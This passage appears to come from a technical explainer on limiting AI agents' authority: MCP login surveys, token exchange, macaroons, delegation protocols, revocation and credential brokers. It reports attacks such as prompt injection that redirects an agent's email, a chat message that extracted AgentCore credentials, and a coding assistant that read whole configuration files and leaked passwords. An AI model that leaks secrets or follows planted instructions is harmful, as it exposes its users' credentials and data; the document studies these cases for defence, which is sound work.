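The extension is less helpful for least privilege. The identity provider records that the manager belongs to the finance department, but not that today's task involves only one folder and Alice. Anthropic advertises that services are already connected when an employee first opens Claude, and one of its customers describes 2,000 employees set up this way. This is convenient, but an agent with seven connected services can reach more than one whose user has connected only the file store. A company can reduce the problem by approving few services and narrow scopes for each group. The extension makes such a policy easier to enforce, but it makes it just as easy to give every employee's agent too much access.

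It also requires support from the identity provider, the agent's program and the service. Okta was the first identity provider to offer it. The first agent programs to support it were Anthropic's products and Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code. Seven services took part at launch, including Asana, Atlassian and Figma, and WorkOS reports that Datadog, Notion and Slack have since joined. A company whose file store isn't on the list has to keep asking employees for consent or add the support itself.

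### Where MCP's rules don't apply

Authorization is optional in the MCP specification, so a server with no login can still comply. The detailed authorization requirements apply only to servers that choose to support it. This is reasonable for a server that publishes weather forecasts, which has little need to know who is asking, but it also means that a server connected to a customer database can comply without a login.

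Local servers are a bigger exception. Many MCP servers run on the user's own computer and exchange messages directly with the agent's program. Under the specification, these servers should take their credentials from the environment instead of using its OAuth procedure. The credential is often stored in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. It is frequently an API key, usually without any of the limits in the sample token. Commands that the agent runs may inherit the same variables and so be able to read the key.

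A local server also normally runs with the same privileges as the agent's program, so it has the same ambient authority over the manager's files. Only the operating system can limit that authority, for example by confining the server to one folder.

### How many MCP servers use OAuth

Estimates of how many MCP servers exist depend on what one counts. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports that the internet-scanning company Censys had found more than 21,000 publicly reachable MCP addresses by May 2026. Bloomberry (2026) counted only servers that companies run for outside users, and found 425 at the end of August 2025 and 1,412 in February 2026.

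The best measurement of logins on remote MCP servers is *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026). This is a different team from the Zhou and Zhang who wrote the survey of access control. They searched two databases of internet-connected systems for signs of MCP and found 28,715 candidates. They then sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that responded correctly.

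| Login method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |

Among the servers that required a credential, OAuth and fixed credentials were almost equally common, with OAuth at 51%. The method seems to identify MCP servers reliably, since two researchers who checked a random sample of 100 found only one that wasn't an MCP server. But it counts addresses, so a hobby project counts the same as a service with a million users, and a service with several addresses can appear more than once. When the team later examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers, it set aside 387 as duplicates. The study also excludes local servers and those inside company networks.

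Most of the 41% of servers with no login probably expose no sensitive data. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of them, and most were tests or demonstrations without any. But one company had put its customer management system online by mistake, and anyone could look up more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers.

Padilla's newer measurement, from July 2026, found much less use of OAuth, but it covered only servers that let strangers connect. Of the 414 servers he tested, 380 lacked OAuth, which leaves only 8% that used it. He excluded servers that demanded a login as soon as his program connected, and those are the most likely to use OAuth, so the May study is still the better guide to MCP servers in general.

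A 2025 study by the security company Astrix found OAuth in only 8.5% of servers and fixed keys in 53%, according to NHI Mgmt Group. Zhou and colleagues' figure for OAuth, a year later, is more than three times as high. OAuth's share may well have risen, but the two studies can't show by how much, because Astrix examined published source code, much of it for local servers, while Zhou and colleagues contacted running remote ones. Astrix also found that 79% of the servers with API keys received them through environment variables, which is consistent with the specification's guidance for local servers.

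Whether a server requires a login often depends on where its developer hosts it. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) contacted 76 working servers from two public registries. Of the 56 hosted on the platform Smithery, 53 required a login and none listed its tools without one. Of the 20 hosted elsewhere, ten required a login and seven were open. The sample is small, and Sohail dates the data to June 2025. Smithery puts its own OAuth login in front of every server it hosts. That default is a simpler explanation for the difference than the one Sohail raises, that developers who choose Smithery may be more careful anyway. This suggests that a few hosting companies could raise OAuth's share faster than thousands of developers acting separately.

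A server that uses OAuth may still implement it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers in detail and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Some of the flaws could have let an attacker take over a user's account. The sample probably exaggerates the problem, because the team could test only servers that let unknown programs register, and had to leave out 316 that were protected by strict company access controls. Frequent changes to the rules may partly explain the flaws. MCP's first specification, in November 2024, required no login for remote servers. Revisions in March, June and November 2025 added OAuth, audience checks and a new way for programs to identify themselves, so a developer who followed one version could be out of date by the next.

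## Passing limited authority to other agents and services

Suppose the manager wants a second agent to check the report before Alice sees it. The report agent sends the draft to a review agent that another team runs. The draft's totals come from a spreadsheet in the shared folder, so the review agent uses a calculation service to recalculate them. In the file store, the report agent needs access to the folder, the review agent needs access to the draft and the spreadsheet, and the calculation service needs access to only the spreadsheet.

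### What a copied token gives away

If the report agent sent its own token along with the draft, and the review agent forwarded it to the calculation service, all three would get the files they need. But because the token's scope is "files:read", the calculation service could also read every other file the manager can open. As with a shared service account, the log wouldn't show which of the three programs made each request, and the administrator couldn't block one without stopping the others.

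A token bound to the report agent's key would prevent this. But the other programs would still need access to the files, and a company without a better way to provide it may go back to an ordinary bearer token.

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) simulated an environment with 8,100 possible actions and ran 2,000 random scenarios in which an attacker takes over a sub-agent, an agent that does part of another agent's task. The attacker could perform all 8,100 actions when the sub-agent held a copy of the first agent's broad token, but only 1.5 on average when a separate program issued a new, narrower token at each handover.

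Neither number is surprising, since the copied token permitted everything by design and 1.5 is the average size of a sub-task. The simulation is more useful for showing how exposure changes with the number of systems. Doubling the company's systems doubles what a copied token exposes but doesn't change what the narrow token exposes. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells software for controlling agents' access.

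Dantuluri and Sundi also report that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three widely used toolkits for building agents, have no built-in limits on what one agent passes to another. MCP's authorization rules restrict where a token can be used, but they don't narrow permissions from one agent to the next. The researchers ran their attacks only on LangGraph and judged the others from their code or specifications.

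### Token exchange

RFC 8693, a 2020 standard usually called token exchange, lets a program trade one token for another with a different destination, holder or set of permissions. The review could work like this:

1. The report agent obtains a token addressed to the review agent and sends it with the draft. The token names the manager as the person behind the request and the report agent as the program acting for her.
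2. The review agent sends the authorization server an exchange request. The "subject_token" field contains the token it has just received, and the "actor_token" field contains the review agent's own proof of identity. The "audience" field names the file store, and "scope" lists the permissions the agent wants.
3. The authorization server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for the manager. The token from step 1 can help by naming the review agent in a field called "may_act".
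4. The server issues a new token for the file store, and the review agent uses it to fetch the draft and the spreadsheet.
5. The review agent obtains another token, addressed to the calculation service, which exchanges it in the same way for a file-store token of its own.

The table shows the two tokens that reach the file store.

| Field | Review agent's token | Calculation service's token |
|---|---|---|
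| Subject (sub) | manager | manager |
| Actor (act) | review-agent, with report-agent nested inside | calculation-service, with review-agent nested inside, and report-agent inside that |
| Audience (aud) | file-store | file-store |
| Scope (scope) | review-files:read | figures:read |

The outermost name in the actor field identifies the program using the token now, and the nested names identify the programs that acted before it. Under the standard, the file store should decide whether to grant access based on the token's main fields and the current actor, and treat the earlier names as information only. An investigator can read the whole chain in the log, but the file store shouldn't refuse the calculation service because the report agent is untrusted.

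Sources disagree about whether token exchange keeps a record of the original chain. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, which proposes a rival design, writes that it doesn't, while Dantuluri and Sundi write that it does. Both can be right, because the actor field is optional. If the server leaves it out, the new token names only the manager, and the file store can't distinguish the calculation service's requests from hers.

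Narrowing is also optional, because the standard leaves the new token's permissions to the server's own rules. A badly configured server could give the calculation service the same "files:read" scope as the report agent. The two narrow scopes in the table are invented, and they would work only if the company had defined them. Every handover also needs a working connection to the authorization server. If the review agent belonged to another company, the two companies would first have to agree whose server to trust.

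### Macaroons: restrictions a recipient cannot remove

A macaroon is a token whose holder can restrict what it permits without contacting any server. Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons in 2014. The format relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the key.

Suppose the file store has a secret key K and issues macaroon number 17. It computes the first signature from the key and the macaroon's identifier:

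s₀ = HMAC(K, "macaroon 17")

Each restriction then produces a new signature, with the previous signature as the key:

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only the shared folder")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only the draft and the spreadsheet")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "only the spreadsheet")

The file store adds the first restriction and gives the report agent the identifier, the restriction and s₁. The report agent adds the second restriction, computes s₂ and sends the updated macaroon to the review agent. The review agent adds the third restriction and sends the calculation service the identifier, all three restrictions in readable text, and s₃. The only signature in each macaroon is the latest one.

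When the calculation service asks for the spreadsheet, the file store starts from K and computes the four signatures in order. If the last one matches s₃, nobody has tampered with the list. The file store then checks every restriction and refuses the request unless all of them hold.

Suppose the calculation service tries to read the draft as well. It could delete the third restriction from the list, but the file store would then compute s₂ and require a match. The service has only s₃ and can't compute s₂ from it. Deleting the second restriction and keeping the third also fails, because the file store would require HMAC(s₁, "only the spreadsheet"), and the service doesn't have s₁. The service can add a fourth restriction by using s₃ as the key, but even adding "all files" would not give it more access, because the other three restrictions would still apply.

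A recipient can't remove restrictions from a macaroon, but the sender can fail to add them. The review agent still has s₂, so if it passes its macaroon on without the third restriction, the calculation service can read the draft too. Having ordinary software add the restriction is therefore safer than relying on a language model to do so.

A macaroon also lists restrictions without showing who added them, and a basic one is a bearer token. Prakash raises the further objection that checking a macaroon requires the secret key, so every service that can check one can forge one. This hardly matters when the file store checks its own macaroons, since it could hand out its files anyway. But if the file store and the mail service share a key, an intruder who breaks into either could forge tokens for both.

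### How designs for AI agents build on these ideas

Several designs for agents combine and extend these methods. The earliest covered here is a credential that South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, nine months before South's paper for the OpenID Foundation. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) controls which agents may contact each other. In Prakash's AIP, each agent signs what it passes on. CAPMAS, which Zhou and Zhang describe briefly in their survey, selects permissions by the meaning of the task and puts them in macaroons. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) addresses how to withdraw a delegation, and *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) records delegations in a database that services consult at every request.

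| Design | What it ties together | What the others must trust |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | A person, an agent and a set of permissions | The login provider that vouches for the person |
| SAGA | One pair of agents, with an expiry time and a request limit | A central registry, which also has to make sure that people register the agents |
| AIP | Every handover in one chain | The signing keys that agents or their organizations publish |
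| CAPMAS | Permissions chosen for a task | Whatever chooses the permissions, possibly a language model |
| VERA | One delegation between two agents | Each organization's signing key, and its honesty about which delegations its agents have accepted |
| Ibrahim and Li | A chain from a person to an agent, and the agent's current session | One central permission database and whoever writes to it |

South and colleagues extend OAuth with a credential that can also describe an agent's limitations. They imagine a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary account. The portal treats the agent as able to use everything in the patient's record, including a specialist's video, and the doctor overlooks a note saying that the agent didn't use all the information. A credential that stated the limitation would have let the portal prompt a person to review the video. The idea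 is sensible, but Syros and colleagues point out that nobody had implemented or evaluated the design in a real system.

In SAGA, an agent that wants to contact another first asks the registry for a one-time key. The receiving agent's owner decides who can get these keys and how many. The receiving agent then issues a token that works only between those two agents, for a limited time and number of requests. One sample policy allows a particular calendar agent 15 keys. If each token permits ten requests, the calendar agent can send at most 150 requests unless the owner allows more, even if an attacker has taken it over.

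Syros and colleagues tested eight kinds of attack. SAGA blocked seven, including one by an agent that had stolen a token issued to another. In the eighth, a malicious agent used its own valid token and got through until the token ran out. In the timing tests, with agents in Asia and Europe and the registry in the western United States, SAGA added 0.165 seconds per task. The fastest task took 28 seconds, so the delay was at most about 0.6% of the task time. SAGA controls who may talk to the review agent, but the file store still needs its own rules about what that agent may read.

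Each handover adds one signed block to an AIP token. The first block sets the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of handovers. Each later block names the agent passing authority on, the agent receiving it and the reason, and can only narrow the authority granted by earlier blocks. AIP uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to forge one. A token with five handovers is under 2.5 kilobytes and takes less than a millisecond to check. In ten runs with a real language model, AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds.

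AIP also rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's security test, while ordinary signed tokens rejected 400. This is weaker evidence for AIP than the totals suggest, because the test repeated six attacks 100 times each, and the two that ordinary tokens missed broke rules that only AIP has: a limit on handovers and a requirement to state a reason.

Ibrahim and Li keep the permissions out of the token. In their system, an agent may open a file only if it has an active session in the right part of the organization and a chain of current delegations leads back to a person who may open the file. They prove that the system never grants access without both, and that adding agents doesn't change people's own permissions. The proof doesn't guarantee that each agent passes on less authority than it received, because the organization has to define what counts as a narrower scope.

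Looking up a delegation chain at every request takes time. In the largest document-sharing test, which used synthetic data with about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took 6.8 milliseconds with agents and 5.3 without. The mean more than doubled, so some checks became much slower. Even a slow check would hardly be noticeable for an agent that waits seconds for its model.

These evaluations show that narrowing authority adds very little time. They are weaker evidence of security in practice, because the designers attacked their own systems and mostly assumed that the registry, the keys and the checking software worked correctly. Dantuluri and Sundi tested what happens when such an assumption fails. Their system resisted 11 attacks on its design and all 200,000 forged tokens, but a stolen token worked once the attacker could also present the victim's identity document.

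### Limits that no single token can carry

The manager now lets the report agent buy one market dataset. The report agent asks two purchasing agents to look for a good one and gives each a token that permits one purchase. Both agents buy a dataset, so the manager pays for two even though neither agent exceeded its own limit. Zhou and Zhang use a case like this to show that checking each agent separately can miss a breach of the task's overall limit.

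Attenuation checks each token only against the one it came from, so it doesn't limit what several tokens permit together. Prakash explains that a budget in an AIP token is a ceiling for that token, not a running balance. An agent with a $5 budget could therefore give ten sub-agents tokens with $5 budgets, and every token would pass its checks although together they permit $50 of spending. A token for one purchase will also work twice if the shop doesn't record that it has been used.

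The report agent could divide the limit in advance, for example by giving the ten sub-agents 50 cents each. The only shared record this needs is what each sub-agent has spent, but one may run out while another has money left. A single dataset purchase also can't be divided between two purchasing agents, so the report agent would have to choose the buyer before either had found anything.

A shared record solves this only if the agents use it correctly. Suppose both agents look up how many purchases remain, both see "1", and both then buy. The record was accurate when each agent read it, but the manager still ends up with two datasets. Zhou and Zhang therefore require the check and the reservation to happen as one indivisible step, so that no other agent can act in between.

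| Event | Available | Reserved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager permits one purchase | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent A reserves it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent B tries to reserve it and fails | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The shop confirms A's purchase | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three numbers always add up to the manager's limit. If the shop rejects A's order, the reserved purchase becomes available again and B can try.

Agent B might ignore the record and go straight to the shop with its token. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by making the reservation before it issues the payment credential. Agent B gets no credential because nothing is left to reserve. Each credential works only once, for one exact transaction, identified by a hash of the payer, the payee, the amount and other details. If agent A changes the amount after approval, the hash no longer matches.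 *Provable Authority* was written by executives of ChainIT, the company that developed the protocol. The paper also notes that the problem is older than AI agents, since two simultaneous payments can exceed an ordinary spending limit when both are checked against the same balance.

Timeouts are harder to handle. Suppose agent A sends its order and the shop doesn't reply, so A can't tell whether the purchase went through. If A repeats the order with the same identifier, a shop that checks for duplicates will not sell the dataset twice. But Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan, perhaps by splitting the order or using a different tool. If A orders from a second shop, that shop has no record of the identifier and will treat the order as new.

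A reservation for the task, rather than for one order, would prevent the second purchase as long as A has to use the shared record. It would have to last until someone found out what happened to the first order, because releasing it after an hour risks buying two datasets. Keeping it indefinitely, however, could leave the report without one.

### Withdrawing permission along a chain

If the manager stops trusting the review agent, she will also want to cut off the calculation service, since it was working for that agent. Token exchange doesn't do this automatically, because the standard creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. Cancelling the old token doesn't necessarily cancel any tokens obtained with it.

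Short lifetimes may not end access soon after a token is cancelled if agents can still exchange it for a new one. Suppose each token lasts 15 minutes, and during an exchange the server checks a token's signature and expiry time but not whether it has been cancelled. The manager cancels the report agent's token just after it is issued. Shortly before that token expires, the review agent exchanges it for a new one with a fresh 15 minutes, and the calculation service later does the same. The last token can then work for almost 45 minutes after the cancellation. The server can prevent this by refusing cancelled tokens in exchanges, or at least by never letting a new token outlast the old one. AIP enforces the second rule, because a block that extends the expiry time fails verification. It otherwise relies on lifetimes of under an hour, and its reference software doesn't check for revoked keys.

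With macaroons, the file store can refuse everything derived from macaroon 17, but that also stops the report agent. Revoking only the review agent's access, and any access it passes on, is possible only if the report agent has already added a restriction such as "only while delegation 5 is active", which the file store checks at each request. In Ibrahim and Li's design, the administrator deletes one delegation from the database, and the next check fails for every agent that depended on it.

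It is harder to decide who should lose access when an agent works for several people. Suppose the finance director's budget agent also uses the review agent, and both the director and the manager have delegated permission to read the same spreadsheet. If the manager's side withdraws its delegation, the review agent should still be able to read the spreadsheet for the director. Liu and colleagues express this with a graph G in which each arrow, or edge, is a delegation. Let reach(G) be all the agents that a chain of arrows connects to a person with authority. If someone withdraws the delegation e, the agents that should lose access are

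reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

An agent loses access only if every chain leading to it used the withdrawn delegation. Here the budget agent still provides a chain to the review agent and the calculation service, so both keep access. Cutting off the review agent and everything after it would be simpler, but it would disrupt the director's work. Having each organization cut off only its own agents is also simple, but it can leave access open if the calculation service belongs to another organization.

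Liu and colleagues compared these rules on 25 combinations of workflow and input built with LangGraph. In 13 of them, at least two agents shared another agent. Across 1,960 withdrawals, cutting off everything downstream gave the right answer 35.7% of the time, and staying within one organization did so 49.0% of the time. Their own rule was right every time, but only because it defines the right answer. The workflows were artificial, so the percentages don't show how often real companies would have this problem. Liu and colleagues also extracted 47 workflow graphs from other developers' LangGraph applications, and 31 contained a step with more than one predecessor, so sharing may be common. However, those graphs show the order of steps, which need not match who delegates to whom.

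A company also has to process simultaneous withdrawals together. If the manager's side and the director's side both withdraw, the review agent should lose access. But if a program considers each withdrawal separately, the other chain still exists each time, so the program leaves the agent's access in place. In about 21% of almost 40,000 simulated sets of withdrawals, this shortcut left at least one agent with access it should have lost.

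The rule works only if any one surviving chain is enough. If company policy required both the manager and the director to approve, the review agent should lose access as soon as either withdrew. The rule determines whether the review agent may still read the spreadsheet, but not on whose behalf. If the agent kept checking the manager's report under the director's permission, it would be a confused deputy with authority from two sources, like Hardy's compiler. The agent should have to show which delegation it is using for each request.

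### Requests already sent

Revoking a permission takes effect only at services that check whether it is still valid. Liu and colleagues determine which agents should lose access but rely on other software to notify the services. A file store that hasn't been notified will keep accepting the review agent's requests.

Even an immediate withdrawal can't undo what has already happened. If the calculation service has read the spreadsheet, cancelling its token prevents another read but doesn't delete its copy. If the report agent has already submitted an email, cancelling its token doesn't stop the mail service from sending it. Stopping it would require a separate cancellation request that the mail service accepts. Once Alice has received the report, nobody can withdraw it by changing permissions.

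When the dataset order goes unanswered, cancelling agent A's permission prevents it from trying again, but the first order may have gone through. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the order, its unknown outcome and the permission under which the agent sent it, until the shop confirms what happened. Only some shops and other services can cancel a pending request or report its status. The manager may be able to get a refund for an unwanted dataset, but can't undo the disclosure if a confidential report goes to the wrong person.

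## Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

Even if the report agent holds only narrow, short-lived tokens, it may still find an administrator's password on the same machine, much as the PocketOS agent found a hosting token in an unrelated file. McDaniel (2026) warns in *AI Insider Threat* that a carefully scoped agent identity "covers only part of its reach", because the agent can also act through any key it finds. A company can remove such keys from the agent's environment. It can also keep the credentials the agent needs in a separate program, so the agent can use them without seeing them.

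### Where an agent meets secrets

A secret is a credential, such as a password or an API key, that protects only while it stays hidden. Developers' computers contain many of them. Programs often read their passwords from a settings file named ".env" or from environment variables, which an agent's commands may inherit. Endor Labs, a software security company, also lists source code, MCP configuration files and data notebooks, which can save a key along with a program's output. Git history is easy to overlook, because a secret deleted from the current code survives in older versions. McDaniel adds logs and command-line sessions.

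An agent can expose a secret just by reading the file that contains it, because the file's contents then go to the model, which often runs on another company's computers. The agent's program may also save the conversation to disk. Instruction files are a particular problem because coding agents read them at the start of every session. Radware's *The New .env* points out that these files exist to supply text to the agent, so any secret in one goes directly into the model's context.

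Udinmwen (2026), in *'I leaked secrets'*, describes a coding assistant that leaked live passwords during a routine code review. It could not find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's environment variables. Over ten sessions it repeatedly read whole configuration files, and the secrets it exposed included production passwords and HR tokens. The article's tags include a security product, NordLayer AI Scout, so the account may come from a company that sells a remedy. The assistant admitted the leak, but its admission is no better as evidence than the PocketOS agent's explanation. Still, the behaviour is easy to believe, since opening the entire file is usually the quickest way to find one setting. Udinmwen adds that agents ignore past warnings, so a developer can't count on a correction carrying over to the next session.

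### Cloud credentials that any program can read

Programs on a rented cloud machine don't need keys stored in files, because a small service on the machine can supply them with temporary credentials. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes this arrangement for AgentCore, Amazon's platform for building and running agents. The customer attaches a cloud role, and the agent's virtual machine can then obtain credentials with that role's permissions.

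The service doesn't distinguish the agent from other code on the machine. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* reports that any code that reaches the virtual machine can read the role's credentials. SPIRE, by contrast, checks which program is asking before it issues an identity. The model's safety training doesn't prevent this, because code can request the credentials without involving the model.

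Sergio Garcia, a researcher at BeyondTrust, also found that a package name could expose those credentials. According to *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026), AgentCore's software had a helper for installing packages in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code. The helper didn't check package names strictly enough, so a specially written name could run commands in the sandbox. If the customer had attached a role, those commands could obtain the role's credentials.

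AWS fixed the flaw in April 2026, Garcia found a way around the fix, and AWS released a second fix in July. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) attributes the first flaw to an incomplete list of forbidden input, the kind of mistake that Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults are meant to prevent. In its bulletin on the second flaw, AWS (2026) thanks Garcia and BeyondTrust and tells customers who can't upgrade not to give the helper untrusted or model-generated text. The advice is sensible but awkward to apply to agents, because a model will often choose the packages.

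The fixes closed this route into the sandbox, but other code running there can still read the credentials of an attached role. BeyondTrust therefore advises customers to attach a role to a code sandbox or browser only if it needs one, and to limit the permissions of every role they do attach. AgentCore's other two components for running agents require a role. BeyondTrust sells a product for storing credentials, but customers can follow this advice without buying anything.

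A second security company, Zenity, showed in October how much a broad role can expose. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that one chat message to a publicly reachable agent was enough to obtain its credentials. Because the default role was so broad, those credentials gave access to every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including source code, private conversations and stored API keys. AWS had made the credentials harder to obtain in February and, according to Zenity, narrowed the default role between June and the end of September. AWS does not consider this a vulnerability. That position would be reasonable if the customer had written the role, but it is less convincing for a default that many customers will never change.

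### Counting leaked secrets

Several companies have searched public code for secrets that AI coding tools may have helped leak. HackerNoobTips' *AI Coding Tools Are Doubling Secret Leak Rates* reports GitGuardian's results, TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports Lakera's, and InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports Apiiro's.

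| Who counted | What they searched | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| GitGuardian | Public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub | A secret in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, against 1.5% of all commits |
| Lakera | About 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software | 428 Claude Code settings files, 33 of them with live credentials |
| Apiiro | Public code repositories | 1,122 secrets in Claude Code's local settings files, and 1,160 in git history, shared settings and chat transcripts |

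GitGuardian's comparison doesn't show that Claude Code doubles the risk. GitGuardian cautions that developers still decide what to accept and publish. Claude Code users may also be writing more programs that need keys for outside services, and a larger commit has more room for a secret. A fairer test would compare similar developers doing similar work with and without the tool.

Lakera's method is the clearest. One in 13 of the settings files contained live credentials, which is alarming for anyone who has published one. But the 33 files with live credentials came from 30 packages, about one in 1,550 of those Lakera searched. Apiiro gives no comparable total, and its 1,122 may be a count of files rather than secrets.

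When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the approved command in a settings file, along with any password the command contains. This reduces the constant approval requests that NIST warned about, but the password becomes public if the developer publishes the file with the rest of the project. TechTalks reports that ordinary secret scanners often miss these passwords.

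All three companies sell security products, so they benefit when the problem looks large. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate audit of 17,022 agent skills (reusable packages of instructions and code), which found exploitable credential leaks in 520 of them, or 3%. Most leaked secrets probably have little to do with agent settings. TurboGeek's *29 Million Secrets Leaked* gives GitGuardian's count for MCP configuration files as 24,008, which would be less than 0.1% of the 29 million in its title. But these figures cover only what people have published, and an agent on a developer's laptop can also read secrets that were never published.

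### A credential broker, step by step

Suppose the company has deleted every stray password from the report agent's machine. The mail service accepts only an API key, and the key permits everything the manager can do with her mailbox. The agent can use the service without having the key if the company uses a credential broker, a separate program that holds the secrets and makes authenticated requests for the agent.

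1. The agent writes a request to mail the report to Alice. Where the key belongs, it puts a placeholder, such as "manager-mail-key", that the mail service would reject.
2. The request goes to the broker, which runs under another account and preferably on another machine. The broker verifies that the request came from the report agent.
3. The broker checks the destination. It sends the mail key only to the mail service. Without this check, the agent could address a request to an attacker's server and the broker would deliver the key there.
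4. The broker checks the operation. Its rules allow a message to Alice, so it refuses to delete mail or write to Bob.
5. The broker replaces the placeholder with the key and sends the request over an encrypted connection.
6. The mail service replies to the broker, which removes any secrets and passes the rest to the agent.

The last step is necessary because a service may repeat a credential in an error message or return a new one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes removing sensitive fields in its account of least privilege, along with checking the tool and details such as the recipient. Removal is less reliable than the other steps because a broker that searches the reply for the exact key will miss a copy in a different encoding.

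The broker can also set limits that a service doesn't offer. Railway apparently had no token for domain changes alone, but a broker could have held the broad token and forwarded only requests about domains.

None of this works if the agent can bypass or alter the broker. Zhou and Zhang call the approach credential separation and note that it works only if every use of the credential goes through the broker. A forgotten copy of the mail key in a ".env" file would defeat it. Yu and colleagues add that the broker must stay separate from everything the model's output can influence, including the programs that run its tools and the memory it can read. In a response to NIST's concept paper, Project Navi (2026) proposes running the untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged program it calls a runner each in its own isolated container.

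### Variants of the broker

A network proxy is the simplest way to keep secrets out of an agent's reach. The agent's web traffic passes through the proxy, which adds the right key to each request. The agent hardly needs to change, but a proxy that checks only the destination will forward any operation the key permits. Yu and colleagues compared several existing systems using the systems' public documentation. They judged that the open-source proxy Aegis keeps secrets from an agent that an attacker controls, while the proxy arrangement in Anthropic's developer documentation does so only in some deployments.

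A vault stores long-lived secrets and gives the agent a short-lived token when it needs one. BeyondTrust advertises time-limited access and regular replacement of the stored secrets. But the agent makes the request itself, with a working credential that an intruder can copy. AgentCore's credentials were also temporary, but they were still valuable to an attacker.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the real credential behind a session proxy. The agent submits a plan, MiniScope works out which permissions the plan requires, and the user approves any that are new. The agent receives a session token and attaches it to each request. MiniScope intercepts the request, checks it against the session's permissions, replaces the token with the user's real credential and forwards the request. A thief who copies the session token can't use it directly with a service such as email. Permissions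 that the user grants for one session expire when it ends, but the user can also choose "always allow".

Yu and colleagues' Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) goes further by tying each use of a secret to an operation the user has approved.

| Variant | What the agent holds | What limits a request |
|---|---|---|
| Network proxy | A placeholder, or nothing | The proxy's rules, which may cover only the destination |
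| Vault | A short-lived working token | The token's scope, which the service checks |
| MiniScope | A session token | The permissions the user has granted |
| SUDP | A reference to the secret | The operation, or the range of operations, that the user has approved |

### How SUDP ties a secret to one operation

In SUDP, a custodian holds the secrets in an encrypted store. The manager's approval both authorizes the operation and unlocks the store:

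1. The agent proposes an operation o: use the mail key to send this report to Alice before noon.
2. The custodian generates a random value r, which works only once, and sends o and r to the manager's phone.
3. The phone displays the operation. If the manager agrees, she approves it with a passkey, a login key that never leaves her device. The passkey signs the value

   β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

Here H is a hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data, and the label is fixed text that marks the signature's purpose.
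4. The same use of the passkey also produces a key that unlocks the custodian's store. The phone sends this key and the signature to the custodian over a protected connection.
5. The custodian recalculates β from the operation it received and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the custodian unlocks the mail key, sends the report and returns only the result to the agent.

If the agent changes Alice to Bob after the manager has approved, H(o) changes, which changes β. The signature no longer matches, so the custodian refuses. An attacker who resubmits the original approval also fails, because the custodian has already used up r.

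The protection covers only what the description includes. If the custodian left blind-copy recipients out of o, the agent could blind-copy Bob and the signature would still match. Yu and colleagues therefore require the description to include every detail that affects the authority the agent is using, and require the phone to display all of it faithfully.

Instead of approving every message, the manager can sign a standing approval with an expiry date. This would suit a report that goes out on Fridays while she is away. Yu and colleagues recommend standing approvals for repeated, low-risk operations such as reading an inbox, and single-use approvals for actions that could do more harm.

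### What brokers cost

Brokers add little computing time. Over 100 runs, an SUDP request took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 for a direct call, so the protocol added 0.76 milliseconds. Under a standing approval, the recurring time per call was 0.52 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues ran the test on one machine and simulated the passkey in software, so these figures exclude the time a person takes to approve. If the manager took five seconds to read the request, that would be more than 6,000 times as long as the 0.76 milliseconds the protocol added.

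MiniScope added 1% to 7% to an agent's running time, although the paper's abstract gives the upper figure as 6%. Zhu and colleagues used the documented operations and permissions of ten real services, including Gmail and Slack, but a language model wrote the users' requests. They also simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope asked for confirmation 18% to 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. This is better than approving every operation, but users at the upper end would still face a request more than half the time.

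The evidence on security is mostly theoretical. Yu and colleagues prove that SUDP has six of the seven security properties they define, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, protecting the custodian's memory while it works, requires special hardware. They have not yet had software check the proofs. In their comparison, none of the four existing systems for holding secrets tied a secret to an operation the user had approved. But they chose the criteria with this problem in mind and caution that the ratings are not a general ranking.

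### Misuse through the broker

A broker can stop the agent from copying a secret, but not from misusing it. If planted text tells the report agent to write to Bob and the broker checks only the destination, the broker will add the key and send the message, becoming a confused deputy itself. The mail service can't detect the problem either because, as *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains, all actions within a token's scope look the same to the server.

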